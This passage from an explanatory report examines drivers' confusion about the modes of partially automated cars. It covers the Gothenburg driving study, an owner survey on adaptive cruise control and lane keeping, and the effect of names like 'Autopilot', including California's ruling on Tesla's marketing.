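Both cases have the same number of confused drivers, including four who go unnoticed because they keep their hands on the wheel. A researcher who observes only hand position cannot tell which calculation applies.

Plum and Shi recommend combining several measures, and the Gothenburg researchers did this to some extent. The driver who let go of the wheel at Level 2 also said it wasn't clear "when I should be in control", which is much better evidence of confusion than video alone would have been. The BMW driver's case is fairly convincing too, because he said at the time that the accelerator wasn't working. But comments can also mislead, since a driver who has to talk about the car may pay more attention to its modes than usual.

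### What 16 drivers can establish

The Gothenburg drives show that a briefing and a clear display do not reliably prevent mode errors, but the sample is too small to estimate precisely how common the errors are. Five of 16 drivers (31%) let go of the wheel at Level 2, and the true share among similar drivers could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 56%.

Missing rare events is a bigger problem. If mode confusion put a driver in serious danger once every 1,000 hours of driving, researchers would have about a 1% chance of seeing it happen in 12 hours. The absence of any crash in these studies therefore provides almost no evidence about the risk.

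The drivers were also new to the car and had a test leader in the passenger seat. Drivers new to a car probably make more errors than experienced users, as the confusion at the first takeover request suggests. But drivers may take fewer risks when someone is watching. Kim and colleagues recognise that a drive of under an hour cannot show the effects of long-term use.

### Owners who do not know what their car can do

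In a 2025 survey, Mohammad and colleagues asked 1,487 American car owners and lessees whether their cars had adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance. They included only models from 2021 or later on which both features were standard, according to a Consumer Reports catalogue, so the correct answer was always yes.

For adaptive cruise control, 17.1% of respondents wrongly answered no. For lane keeping assistance, 29.4% did, or about 437 people. Some of them were confident in their wrong answer. Owners of older cars were wrong more often and were less confident.

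Owners who were both right and confident tended to mention that they had used the feature, that the car gave clear feedback or that the dealer had explained the feature. Those who were wrong or unsure often mentioned a lack of information or said they had never tried it. Mohammad and colleagues suggest more visible status displays and a guided first use, but call for tests of both. Their data cannot show that either would work, because people interested in a feature may be more likely to try it and to ask the dealer about it.

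The survey is limited as a measure of over-reliance because all the cars had both features, so it could detect only owners who wrongly thought a feature was missing. Such an owner might be surprised when the car tugs at the steering wheel, but is unlikely to leave the steering to a feature they don't know about. Believing that a car has lane keeping when it does not is more dangerous. To measure that mistake, researchers would have to include cars without the feature.

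The percentages may also understate how many owners don't know, because some who correctly answered yes were probably guessing. On the other hand, the researchers checked answers against a catalogue of what each model should have and did not inspect the cars, so some answers marked wrong may have been right.

This survey is still better than one that relies on self-reports alone, because it checked the answers against an outside record. A survey that asked owners whether they had ever been confused about the mode would miss everyone who had been confused without noticing. But a driver who correctly reports which features a car has may still not know which one is on at a given moment.

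### Names that drivers read before they drive

Drivers usually come across a system's product name before they see its dashboard symbol, so the name is an early mode label. It can suggest what the system does and what the driver must do, but it can't show whether the system is on, because it stays the same whatever the car is doing.

The word "pilot" does not tell drivers a system's level of automation, since it appears in the names of two Level 2 systems, Volvo's Pilot Assist and Tesla's Autopilot, and a Level 3 system, BMW's Personal Pilot. Someone who moves from the BMW to the Tesla could reasonably but wrongly expect the same freedom to look away. BMW's "Assisted Driving Mode" is a better name because "assisted" implies that the driver is still driving, but adding "Plus" does not tell the driver what has changed.

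Survey evidence suggests that names influence what people think is safe. Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, surveyed about 2,000 drivers on the names of five Level 2 systems and published the full results in 2020. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with no more than about a third for each of the other names. Respondents judged the names without driving the cars, so the survey measured first impressions, which Tesla's publicity may have shaped as much as the word itself did.

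A name is rarely the only thing that shapes how drivers understand a system. Novakazi and colleagues cite an experiment by Singer and colleagues in which both branding and training affected what drivers expected of a partly automated car. In Czupi and Shi's comparison of displays, those that combined meaningful names with reminders of the driver's role improved understanding. Some of the Gothenburg drivers had formed expectations from articles about other cars, and a carefully chosen name on the Volvo's dashboard might not have changed those expectations.

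In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading customers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025, the department adopted an administrative law judge's finding that Tesla's use of these terms was deceptive. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the department gave the company time to change its marketing first.

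Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving, and stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California. In February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend Tesla's licence. This removed the immediate threat to Tesla's sales but did not necessarily end the legal dispute over the finding.

The ruling concerned what Tesla told customers, and a name can be legally misleading even if no one has measured how many crashes it causes. "Supervised" puts the driver's duty into the name, as Koopman's proposed modes do. Researchers could test whether this helps by asking new owners what they may do while the system is on, and comparing their answers with those of people who bought the same system under the old name. They would also have to observe some of these owners driving, since an owner who gives the right answer may still look away from the road.
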